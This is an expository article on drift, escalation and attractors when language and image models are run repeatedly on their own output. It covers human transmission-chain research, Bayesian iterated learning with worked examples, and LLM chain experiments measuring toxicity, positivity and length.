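# Drift, escalation and attractors when language and image models are run on their own output

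## What iterated generation is, and how drift and escalation are defined

Iterated generation is any process in which a model's output becomes part of the input for its next output. It happens when a language model revises its own draft several times, and when one model summarises another model's summary. It also happens in every chatbot conversation, because the chatbot's earlier replies stay in the input for its next one. Each step may change the content only slightly, but the changes can add up over many steps. Researchers want to know whether they lead to extreme content, bland content, repetition, or nowhere in particular.

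Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, printed one such run almost in full. It began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." A small language model was told to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. It rewrote the sentence fifty times, each time working only from the latest version. After one step, music had "the remarkable ability to bridge cultural divides". By step 20 it was working through "a shared emotional vocabulary", although the original doesn't mention emotion. The final version has 27 words, up from 11, and in it music has been "fostering connections across cultures and time zones", with time zones in place of generations. Although nearly every rewrite is a passable paraphrase of the version before it, the final version is a poor paraphrase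 of the original sentence.

### How a model produces output

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the program draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If $z_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing $w$ is

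$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/\tau}}$$

Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and the rest have a negligible chance of being chosen. At a temperature of 1, the first has a 73% chance. Its chance rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, which researchers call greedy decoding, and the same input then gives nearly the same output every time.

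The context is the text and images a model is given to produce its next output. Only the context and the model's trained parameters influence that output. If a program leaves the original sentence out of the context, as Tacheny's did after the first step, the model can compare its new rewrite only with the previous one.

Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided at each step by a numerical representation of the prompt. Other image generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds text. A prompt rarely specifies everything in a picture, so the generator fills in the rest, such as the lighting and background, from patterns in its training images. In a loop, a second model describes the picture in words, and the description becomes the next prompt. The description leaves out most of what the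 picture contains, so content can change both when the picture is described and when the next one is generated.

Researchers usually measure how far content has moved by embedding distance. A separate model turns each text or image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and items with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two vectors then measures their difference in meaning. Raw similarity scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale even for unrelated sentences, so Tacheny rescaled them to match human judgements. On the rescaled measure, where 1 means identical, each version of the music sentence scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the version just before it, while the score against the original settled near 0.75. A run can therefore change little at each step and still end up some way from its source. Embedding distance is also poor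 at detecting factual errors, since one wrong date in a long text barely changes the vector.

### What passes from one step to the next

In a transmission chain, each person or model receives only what the previous one produced, changes it and passes it on. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the design with human participants in 1932. The music run is a chain with one model in every position. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain as a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities for the next sentence depend only on the current one. Once a detail drops out, it can therefore come back only if the model happens to supply it again. If decoding is fully deterministic, a chain that produces the same sentence twice must repeat the same loop forever.

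In a conversation, the whole history is carried forward, so the model's earlier outputs stay in its context and influence later ones. This is called self-conditioned generation. The other speaker may be a person or, in self-play, a second instance of the same model. The starting point stays in the context, which might limit drift compared with a chain, but the model's mistakes stay there too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a number in a list at each turn and add it to a running total, then edited the transcripts so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose, so the errors were causing new ones. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that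 reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

A careful model can recompute sums, but habits of style and unnoticed assumptions are harder to catch. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real chat logs with four models, three of them open reasoning models, and found errors, inventions and stylistic quirks spreading from earlier replies to later ones. They call this context pollution. In one log, a user asked for code using one data-analysis method, then asked for a different method. With its previous reply in context, the model carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly. Replacing all the model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often produced answers that an AI grader judged as good as those produced with the full transcript.

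The third set-up adds an outside party who selects or scores the outputs, so the direction of change comes partly from outside the model. This party may be a program that keeps the best of several drafts, or an attacker attempting a multi-turn jailbreak, which uses a series of messages to obtain forbidden output. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this outside influence can matter. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its own standing instructions, worked on arithmetic problems. When a copy went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions that the same model had rewritten from those of a successful copy. The rewriting request never varied, and no copy was told the rules of the market.

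Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds in a market that fined wrong answers, but fell from 37% to 10% in one that charged for every token of output. The second market wasn't meant to reward wrong answers, but copies that wrote less got more sums wrong, so selecting for brevity also selected for errors. When the researchers removed copies at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance.

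That last condition is there because selection can hide what a model would do by itself. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection and had models alter a small program 300 times, accepting every valid change. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already occurred. A conventional algorithm that makes random changes showed no comparable convergence. With selection, an observer might have taken the models' convergence as a sign that the search had found good solutions.

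The rule for what to carry forward can matter even within one set-up. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted foreign text into 30-step loops, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini, and checked where each run ended. When the program kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens permanently moved about 36% of runs out of their original region of meaning. When it kept the full history, the share rose to about half at 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. Longer memory therefore made the disturbance more likely to last, which counts against the idea that history mainly acts as an anchor. Kaplanski also ran loops in which each output replaced the last, but their instructions differed too, so they do not isolate the effect of the rule. Random sampling alone, which affects every experiment of this kind, caused about 35% of paired runs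 with the same prompt and no insertion to end in different regions.

None of these set-ups involves training, so the model stays fixed and only its input changes. Model collapse, by contrast, occurs when developers train new models on the output of older ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines it as the decline in performance that follows as more synthetic data enters the training of each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found this decline when synthetic data replaced the original data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original.

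### Drift, escalation and attractors

Drift is cumulative change in some property of the content over iterations, in any direction. The growth of the music sentence from 11 words to 27 is drift in length. Persona drift is a chatbot's gradual move away from the character or instructions it started with. Escalation is drift toward the extreme end of a scale, such as toxicity, intensity or harmfulness. For example, a complaint might turn into an accusation and then a threat over ten rewrites.

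An attractor is a state, or small set of states, that an iterated process approaches from many different starting points. In the rephrasing experiments in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), toxicity fell to almost zero whatever the first text was like, so near-zero toxicity was an attractor. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. If rude and polite letters both ended up polite while poems stayed poems, the letters would share a basin and the poems would lie outside it.

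A limit cycle is an attractor in which the process alternates among a few states instead of settling on one. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a model using greedy decoding kept changing "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back.

These terms come from the mathematics of dynamical systems but are used more loosely here. Nobody can write down equations for how a language model rewrites text and prove that the process converges. Researchers instead observe a finite number of steps and decide how close outputs must be to count as one state. For the music run, Tacheny found five clusters with a strict threshold, two with a medium one and one with a loose one. A single run from one sentence is also not enough to establish that other starting sentences would lead to the same state.

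An attractor describes a pattern of change without explaining its cause. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in a passage quoted in *What are cultural attractors?*, calls it "an abstract, statistical construct" and points out that it does not physically attract anything. Saying that toxicity has an attractor near zero does not identify the cause, which could be the training data, later fine-tuning or the wording of the instruction.

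### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Content becomes more extreme when it moves toward one end of a scale, so escalation can only be judged on a named scale. One chain run by Perez and colleagues began with an insulting message to a former friend and ended, after fifty continuations, as a tender farewell to a friend who had died. Toxicity fell and warmth rose, so whether the chain escalated depends on which of the two is measured.

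Testing whether content is becoming more generic requires comparing runs that began differently to see whether they end up alike. Gurkan and colleagues cite work by Hintze and colleagues in which 700 separate loops between pictures and descriptions converged on just 12 visual motifs. The music sentence may read like a platitude by step 50, but it was fairly close to one at the start.

Repetition, by contrast, can be seen within a single run, when the process returns to its own earlier states. Whether a run counts as repetitive can depend on the level of detail considered. In the program-rewriting chains, many versions differed from all earlier ones in some detail, such as a left turn in place of a right turn, while the underlying structure kept recurring. Repetition also doesn't imply a loss of meaning. The model that alternated between "begin" and "start" could have continued for a thousand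 steps without misrepresenting its source.

Faithfulness depends only on how the output compares with the source. Tacheny ran a second loop with the same model and music sentence, this time instructing the model to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and the output never settled in fifty steps. Because the model was told to produce unfaithful output, the result is weak evidence about its own tendencies, but it does show that output can lose the source's content completely without becoming repetitive.

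Readers do not necessarily notice such losses. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) gave people either original texts or versions that had gone through 100 passes between AI systems. The processed versions conveyed the facts less well, offered fewer viewpoints and had less emotional effect, yet readers found them more polished and more credible. Quality ratings alone would have suggested that the texts were improving.

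## Human transmission chains and the theory of why they converge

The transmission chain began as a way to study memory. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett described serial reproduction, in which each participant studied the previous participant's version of a story or drawing and reproduced it from memory. The best-known text he used was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his British participants gradually reshaped to fit what they were used to, for example by turning canoes into boats.

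In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) attribute three mechanisms of change to Bartlett: levelling, sharpening and assimilation. The names are more familiar from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's research on rumour in the 1940s. Levelling simplifies and shortens the account by dropping details. Sharpening emphasises particular details, which then take up more of the account. Assimilation brings the account closer to what people already know or expect. Levelling tends to make content plainer, and sharpening can make it more extreme. Assimilation could do either, depending on what people expect.

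Bartlett could not show that expectations caused the changes, because he had not measured them beforehand. Once a story has changed, researchers can easily think of an expectation that fits the change. A better test needs a task for which they already know what people expect.

### Chains with a predictable destination

In 2007, psychologists ran such a test with 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and guessed the height of the vertical bar paired with it. During training, the computer showed the correct height after each of 50 guesses so the student could learn the rule linking the two lengths. The student then made 50 more guesses without feedback, which became the "correct" answers for the next student. The students did not know that their answers would train someone else.

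The experiment had 32 chains of nine students. Eight chains began with a rule in which height rose steadily with width, eight with one in which it fell steadily, eight with a U-shaped curve, and eight with random pairings. By the end, 28 chains had settled on a rising straight line, including all eight that had started with one and 20 of the other 24. Three chains ended on a falling line and one did not settle.

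Earlier experiments had found that people guess a rising line first and learn it fastest, so the researchers could predict that the chains would converge on it. The three exceptions suggest that people also have some bias toward the falling line. All eight chains that began with the falling line kept it for at least one generation, and nine generations are too few to tell whether the chains that still had it at the end would have switched.

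The students might have ended up at the rising line in two ways. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* distinguishes information that survives because it is easier to store from information that was never in the source but appears because people who have forgotten tend to make the same guess. The chain filters content in the first case and adds it in the second, though the result can look the same.

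Sentences can change in more ways than straight lines can. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), in *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, recruited 266 people for an online game of Telephone. Each participant heard a recorded sentence against background noise and repeated it aloud, and the next participant heard that new recording. The researchers started with 40 sentences, chosen to range from probable to improbable wording, and followed the chains for about 25 steps.

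One chain began with "your teeth begin breaking up the food by chewing it". The eighth participant said "her key ended up breaking off into her car", and the 25th said "the key to it is upholding the law". Individual steps were fairly accurate, with people repeating about 82% of the words they heard. They were most likely to change words that were rare or hard to predict from the words before them. The sentences therefore drifted toward generic content as they lost their original meaning, though they did not all become the same sentence.

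To measure convergence, Meylan and colleagues used several language models to estimate how probable each sentence was. They sorted the chains into four groups by the probability of the starting sentence, then compared the groups' averages at each step. The variance between groups fell to less than a quarter of its starting value under nearly every model, and to about a tenth under some. Meylan and colleagues caution that the chains had not converged, because the sentences were still becoming more probable at the end. They also acknowledge that the groups could have become more similar for other reasons. For example, many kinds of random change will bring an extreme group back toward the middle.

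### Whether messages become more alarming

We can learn little about escalation from either experiment, since a rising line is no more extreme than a falling one. Messages about danger, however, can become more alarming. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied conversations about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. They ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people, with an average of 10.1, and analysed the first ten people in each. The first participant spent 18 minutes reading six articles that took different views of triclosan, then discussed it with the second participant, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The conversations had no script or time limit.

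The researchers identified 61 distinct pieces of information in the conversations. In a chain they present as typical, the first conversation contained 30 of them. Thirteen of those reached the second conversation, and three reached the last, all distorted. People also introduced seven new pieces, two of which reached the last conversation.

The information in the chains diverged. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another chain's first conversation, rising to 87% by the tenth position. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests, another on breastfeeding and another on environmental damage.

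The tone changed more consistently. On the researchers' fitted curves, the number of statements presenting triclosan as safe fell to about 11% of its starting level by the tenth position, while the number presenting it as dangerous fell to about 24%. The messages escalated in their share of alarming statements, which rose even as the number of such statements fell. In Bartlett's terms, levelling removed most of the content and sharpening changed the emphasis of the rest.

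Some of this escalation may be assimilation to opinions participants already held, and it need not reflect a general preference for bad news. Participants started with fairly high concern about chemicals in food and cosmetics, averaging about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who were more concerned after the experiment tended to have made their messages more negative, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

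Moussaïd and colleagues built a simulation to see where longer chains would go. Each simulated person starts with a level of concern $\alpha^0$ and hears a message in which a share $\sigma$ of the evaluative statements are negative. Their concern then becomes

$$\alpha = \alpha^0 + s(\sigma - \alpha^0)$$

where $s$ measures how easily others influence them. The experiment gave an estimate of 0.45 for $s$. A person who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative therefore moves to $0.3 + 0.45 \times 0.5$, or about 0.53. The person's new level of concern then affects which statements they add or drop. After 50 transmissions, most simulated messages were strongly negative or strongly positive, and even a neutral message passed among neutral people could tip either way.

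Those extremes depend on how the simulation changes a message. A simulated person with a concern of 0.65 is more likely to add a negative statement than to drop one, and more likely to drop a positive statement than to add one. After enough repetitions the positive statements disappear, even though nobody started with a view that extreme. If each person had aimed for a message that was 65% negative, the chain would have stayed near 65%. The experiment was too short and too variable to show which rule describes people better. It supports a moderate shift over ten steps, and only the simulation shows chains continuing to the extremes.

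*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) used written messages, with 154 participants in 14 chains of eight positions each. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements about either nuclear energy or food additives, with seven chains per topic. Participants found nuclear energy more frightening than food additives.

Over the whole experiment, 74% of evaluative statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains, but not along the additive ones. A direct comparison of the two trends found no significant difference, so the results don't establish that frightening topics escalate faster. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

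Jagiello and Hills also tested whether access to the original articles could correct the drift. They split each chain into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person received the original articles along with the fifth person's message, and in the other they received only the message. Access to the articles reduced the rate of distorted statements from 61% to 20% and brought in many new statements. In the nuclear chains, however, the messages written with the articles were still more negative than those at the first position, and their share of negative statements did not differ significantly from that in the branch without the articles. With only seven chains, a modest reduction in negativity would have been hard to detect.

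Prior knowledge was more clearly related to tone. People who knew more about the topic passed on less negative messages, even after Jagiello and Hills accounted for the negativity of what they had received. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, which used the same triclosan articles, reports less amplification under stress. Unpleasant content other than danger also spreads well. In *What are cultural attractors?*, Andrew Buskell cites experiments by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas in which disgust influenced how much people changed and remembered stories. Perez and colleagues note that chains of language models have shown some similar biases.

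### Cultural attraction theory

Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory starts from the idea that people reconstruct what they hear, partly from their own knowledge and interests, rather than simply copying it. If many people reconstruct an idea in similar ways, the changes add up in one direction instead of cancelling out. Other theories of cultural evolution treat transmission mainly as copying with occasional errors, and explain the spread of ideas by which copies people choose to keep. Most researchers, including Sperber, now accept that both processes occur.

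Buskell found that researchers use "attractor", the theory's central term, in four ways: for the pattern in how individuals change ideas, for a point around which ideas cluster, for an idea that is becoming more common, and for the equilibrium at which a population settles. These can coincide when reconstruction is the only force acting on the ideas. Otherwise they may not, so researchers who observe where content ends up may not be able to infer how each step changes it.

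Buskell uses a model of smoking by Nicolas Claidière and Sperber to show how the inference can fail. Each simulated person chooses someone from the previous generation to learn from, then settles on a number of cigarettes a day between 0 and 30. Learning pulls people toward 5 or 25 cigarettes, but they also prefer to learn from people who smoke ten. When that preference is strong enough, the population clusters around ten, although nothing in the learning process favours that number.

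A simple transmission chain avoids this difficulty because each person has only one predecessor and cannot choose whom to copy. Gurkan and colleagues did the equivalent with a chain of models when they removed selection from their program-rewriting experiment. However, a chain leaves out much of what makes ideas spread in a real population.

Buskell also separates three kinds of cause that can produce an attractor: reconstruction during learning, motivation and environment. Motivation explains why people adopted the Manchu haircut when the Qing dynasty made it compulsory on pain of death, even though the order made it no easier to remember. The environment limits what people can make, since they cannot make clay tablets without clay. A loop of language models can have comparable causes. The model's trained tendencies affect how it reconstructs a text, the instruction makes some changes desirable,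 and the context length limit rules out some texts.

Cultural attraction theory is still mostly verbal. It explains why small changes might accumulate, but it does not specify how strong a shared bias must be or how often a chain will end up in the state the bias favours. To work these out, researchers need a model of how people turn what they hear into what they pass on.

### Bayesian iterated learning

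*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proposes a theory of why such chains converge. In its model, each learner sees some data, adopts a hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. In the bar experiment, which the psychologists designed to test this theory, the data were pairs of lengths and the hypotheses were rules connecting them.

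A learner begins with a prior, which assigns each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h)$ before the learner sees any data. The likelihood $p(d \mid h)$ is the probability of seeing data $d$ if $h$ is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data:

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}$$

Here $p(d)$ is the probability of the data, averaged over the hypotheses according to the prior. The learner still has to choose one hypothesis. Suppose the learner samples from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a 70% posterior probability has a 70% chance of being chosen.

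Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a long chain of such learners, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that the probability of the current learner holding each hypothesis already matches the prior. The probability that this learner produces data $d$ is then $p(d)$. To find the probability that the next learner chooses $h$, add up the probability of choosing it after each possible $d$:

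$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}\,p(d) = p(h)\sum_d p(d \mid h) = p(h)$$

The two $p(d)$ terms cancel, and the last sum equals 1 because some data must occur. The next learner's probabilities are therefore the same as the prior, so a chain that reaches the prior stays there.

The second step is to show that chains starting elsewhere converge to the same distribution. This follows from a standard theorem about Markov processes, provided that the chain can eventually move from any hypothesis to any other and does not cycle among them at fixed intervals. If the data always identified the hypothesis perfectly, the first condition would fail because the chain would keep its starting hypothesis forever.

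Only the first learner sees the starting data, but the same prior biases every learner's choice, so the influence of the starting data weakens with each step.

### A worked example

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, and every learner's prior gives A a probability of 0.6. Each learner sees one piece of data, which points to either A or B. There is a 0.8 probability that it points to the hypothesis the previous learner held.

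If the data point to A, the weights are $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ for A and $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$ for B. The posterior probability of A is $0.48/0.56$, or about 86%. If the data point to B, the weights are $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ for A and $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ for B, and the posterior probability of A is $0.12/0.44$, or about 27%.

Now follow one step of the chain. If the previous learner held A, the data point to A 80% of the time and to B 20% of the time. The next learner who samples will choose A with probability

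$$0.8 \times 0.857 + 0.2 \times 0.273 = 0.740$$

If the previous learner held B, the corresponding probability is

$$0.2 \times 0.857 + 0.8 \times 0.273 = 0.390$$

Let $x$ be the share of time the chain spends on A in the long run. The share must be the same after another step, so

$$x = 0.740x + 0.390(1-x)$$

The solution is $x = 0.6$, which equals the prior. If the first learner holds B, the chance of holding A rises to 39% for the second learner, 53% for the third, 57% for the fourth and 59% for the fifth. An individual chain still keeps moving between A and B, and only the proportion of time it spends on each becomes stable.

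The long-run share of A is still 60% whether the data are 55% or 95% reliable, but more reliable data slow convergence. At 55%, the chain reaches that share almost immediately because each learner relies more on the prior. At 95%, a chain that starts at B has only a 53% chance of being at A after ten steps. In a short experiment, a chain that still resembles its source after ten steps may therefore just be converging slowly.

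Learners who always choose the more likely hypothesis produce different results. With 80% reliable data, the probability of A is 86% when the data point to A and 27% when they point to B, so these learners always choose the hypothesis the data point to. The chain changes from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with the same probability. It therefore spends half its time on each, despite the learners' bias toward A.

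When the data are 55% reliable and point to B, A has a weight of $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$ and B has a weight of $0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.22$, so A is still more likely, with a probability of about 55%. A is even more likely when the data point to A. Every learner therefore chooses A regardless of the data, even though the prior probability of A is only 0.6.

The change comes at a reliability of 60%. If the data point to B and have reliability $r$, the learner prefers A when $0.6(1-r)$ is greater than $0.4r$, that is, when $r$ is below 0.6. More generally, with two hypotheses and data of this kind, learners who choose the likelier hypothesis ignore the data whenever the data's reliability is lower than the prior probability of the hypothesis they favor. Even a prior of 0.51 for A would produce A every time if the data were only 50.5% reliable.

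Exaggeration can also occur with fairly reliable data if some of it is uninformative. Suppose half the data fit both hypotheses equally well and the other half are 80% reliable. Learners who see uninformative data choose A, which the prior favors. A learner who follows someone holding A will switch to B only if the data are informative and wrong, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. A learner who follows someone holding B will switch to A if the data are uninformative or wrong, which has probability $0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6$. The chain therefore spends $0.6/(0.6 + 0.1)$, or about 86%, of its time on A.

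The result would be the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.8, because these learners' choices depend only on which option is the favourite. The size of the final effect is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the bias behind it. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* similarly concludes that weak learning biases may be enough to produce features that nearly all human languages share.

Learners thus reproduce a bias when they sample, and exaggerate it when they pick the option they think most likely and have little evidence to counter the bias. People often do something close to sampling. Griffiths and Kalish cite many experiments in which participants chose each option about as often as it was likely to be right, instead of always choosing the best one.

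Language models can do either. They sample at a temperature of 1, and with greedy decoding they always pick the most probable next token. Temperatures in between exaggerate the model's preferences, but less than greedy decoding does. The comparison with the theory is loose, because the theory is about choosing between hypotheses about a whole text, and a model may spread the probability of one meaning over many wordings.

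### Assumptions, and whether a language model has a prior

The theorem requires each learner to see only the data from the previous learner. Jagiello and Hills broke this condition when they reintroduced the original articles, and it fails at every turn of a conversation because earlier messages remain available. The theorem also requires every learner to have the same prior and the same way of choosing. The triclosan participants held widely varying opinions, so their chains did not meet this requirement. Learners must also know how the data are produced, including how reliable they are. Someone who believes that 80% reliable data are only 55% reliable will give the prior too much weight.

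The original model also treats the things people talk about as independent of the language they use. If the structure of the world affects which languages learners find plausible, chains end in languages that reflect both that structure and the learners' biases. Colour words show why these two influences can be hard to separate. In languages with three colour terms, one usually covers light colours, another dark colours and the third reddish ones. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* found that colour terms moved toward such patterns when transmitted in the laboratory, and attributed the effect to cognitive biases.

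A chain with one language model in every position meets some of these conditions better than a chain of people does, because every step has the same biases and no memory of earlier steps. Those biases could count as a prior in the sense Griffiths and Kalish use. They interpret a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, and they include everything that affects this amount, from past experience to limited memory. The learner doesn't have to hold conscious beliefs or perform Bayesian calculations. A language model could fit this description because it writes some kinds of text readily and needs a good deal of prompting to write others.

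Perez and colleagues found that looser instructions produced stronger attractors, so a prior would have to belong to a model together with its instruction and settings, rather than to the model alone. A model can also have biases without combining them with new text in the way Bayes' rule requires. In that case, the theorem does not guarantee that a chain will reveal the biases in their original proportions.

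Researchers would also need to measure the prior independently. If they infer it from where a chain ends, they cannot use it to explain why the chain ended there. The bar experiment avoided this circularity because earlier studies had established which rules people found easiest. For a language model, researchers could first collect what it writes under the same instruction with little or no source text, then check whether chains with different starting points approach that same mix of texts.

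Perez and colleagues treat an attractor as the fixed point of a repeated process, meaning a value that another step would leave unchanged, and estimate it from measured properties of the texts, such as toxicity or length. They chose this approach partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way humans do. It also doesn't require a theory of how the model interprets its input.

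## Chains in which language models pass on a text

An early set of experiments found that a language model showed some of the same preferences as people in the human chains. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the materials from five human studies. They asked it to summarise a story, making it shorter and omitting information if necessary, then gave it the summary with the same request. Each experiment had five chains. The chains had three steps, with a slightly different set-up for one experiment. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and counted which pieces of the original survived.

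ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept more of the bad events, such as sitting next to a man "with a nasty cold", than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. The gap was about 12 percentage points. When a detail was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft, ChatGPT mostly chose the worse reading in its summaries.

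In the other experiments, the gap was about 6 points in favour of details that fit gender stereotypes and 32 points in favour of social information. It was largest, at 52 points, for threats in statements about consumer products. ChatGPT kept warnings, such as one about a running shoe that could sprain ankles, and tended to drop milder complaints, such as one about smelly fabric. In two invented creation myths, it favoured negative, social and biologically strange details, such as beard hairs that turned into spiders, by about 8 points.

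These chains provide little evidence about how changes accumulate, because most of the change came in the first step and the story then stayed broadly the same. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that a single summary is enough to produce the biases. Three of the experiments also used only one story each, so their five chains largely repeated the same test. A model that summarises mostly deletes text, so it can make a story more negative mainly by choosing what to leave out or by settling ambiguous details.

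### Fifty steps with three instructions

Perez and colleagues ran much longer chains and gave the models more freedom. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each chain had one of three tasks: rephrase the text without modifying its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The model returned only its new text, so in the third task the next copy of the model received the continuation but not the text before it.

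The researchers chose 20 scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments as starting texts, to cover a wide range on four measures. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that a text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and is calculated from a list of words with emotional ratings. Difficulty is a rough estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words. Length is the number of characters. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of text, task and model, which produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

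Whether GPT-3.5 was asked to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from an insulting message to a former friend, the final text was politer than the original, but only the rephrased version was still about the quarrel. It still broke off the friendship and mentioned Vietnam, where the writer had served, but "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard" had become "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity". When the task was to continue the message, it became a farewell to a dead friend. When the task was to take inspiration from it, the final text advised making time for "genuine connections" in a busy life.

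### How to estimate an attractor

To measure this kind of change, Perez and colleagues compared each property's value in the starting text, $x_0$, with its value after 50 steps, $x_{50}$. They fitted a straight line through the results, with one point for each chain:

$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

The slope $s$ gives the share of an initial difference that remains at the end. If one text starts 0.5 more toxic than another and $s$ is 0.2, its predicted final toxicity is 0.1 higher. The intercept $I$ is the predicted final value for a text that starts at zero.

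Now suppose that the final text becomes the starting text of another 50-step chain, and so on. At the attractor $x^*$, another chain would change nothing, so $x^* = I + s\,x^*$. Solving for $x^*$ gives its position:

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

Subtracting $x^* = I + s\,x^*$ from the first equation shows how fast the text approaches it:

$$x_{50} - x^* = s\,(x_0 - x^*)$$

Each chain multiplies the distance from the attractor by $s$, so after $k$ chains the distance is $s^k$ times its starting value. The distance shrinks toward zero as long as $s$ is between −1 and 1. Perez and colleagues call $1-s$ the attractor's strength. At a strength of 0, the chain preserves all differences between starting texts, and at 1 the predicted ending is the same for every starting text.

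If $I = 0.04$ and $s = 0.2$ for toxicity, a text that starts at 0.8 is predicted to reach $0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.20$ after the first chain, 0.08 after the second and 0.056 after the third. The limit, or attractor, is $0.04/(1 - 0.2) = 0.05$. Its strength is 0.8 because each chain removes 80% of the remaining distance to it. A text that starts with no toxicity is below the attractor, so it would rise slightly, to 0.04 after one chain.

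To check the method, the researchers also estimated the positions from the first ten steps alone and compared these predictions with the texts at step 50. They judged by eye that the method worked.

The slope was between −1 and 1 in all 72 combinations of property, task and model, so the formula gave an attractor every time. This condition is fairly easy to meet, because a slope near zero means only that the ending doesn't depend on the start, and the endings could still be far apart. If every chain ended at a random level of positivity, the fitted line would be almost flat, and the formula would give a strong attractor at the average. Something like this may have happened with the two Llama 3 models, whose final texts formed two clusters, one more positive than the other. A single estimated position between the clusters would describe few of the texts.

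The strength is also a single score for all 50 steps, so a property that reaches its final level at step 2 gets the same score as one that reaches it at step 50.

Neither problem weakens the toxicity result much, because the researchers also looked at the full distribution of scores at each step and found that it quickly collapsed into a narrow peak near zero. But only the five social media comments were chosen to vary in toxicity, so the line's slope depends heavily on a few toxic texts. A repeat with 100 starting texts gave similar results, though only for the smaller Llama 3 model.

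### What makes the attraction stronger

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, with an estimated difference in strength of between 0.22 and 0.42. Since these tasks differ in several ways, Perez and colleagues ran another experiment that varied only how much the model could change the text, from "very minor" to "radical" changes. More freedom again produced stronger attractors for every property except length. They suggest that length is an exception because a request for minor changes restricts a text's meaning more than its length.

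Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Positivity kept much of its original spread in the rephrasing chains and rose in the two looser tasks. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. A text can therefore become less toxic along a chain without becoming shorter or simpler.

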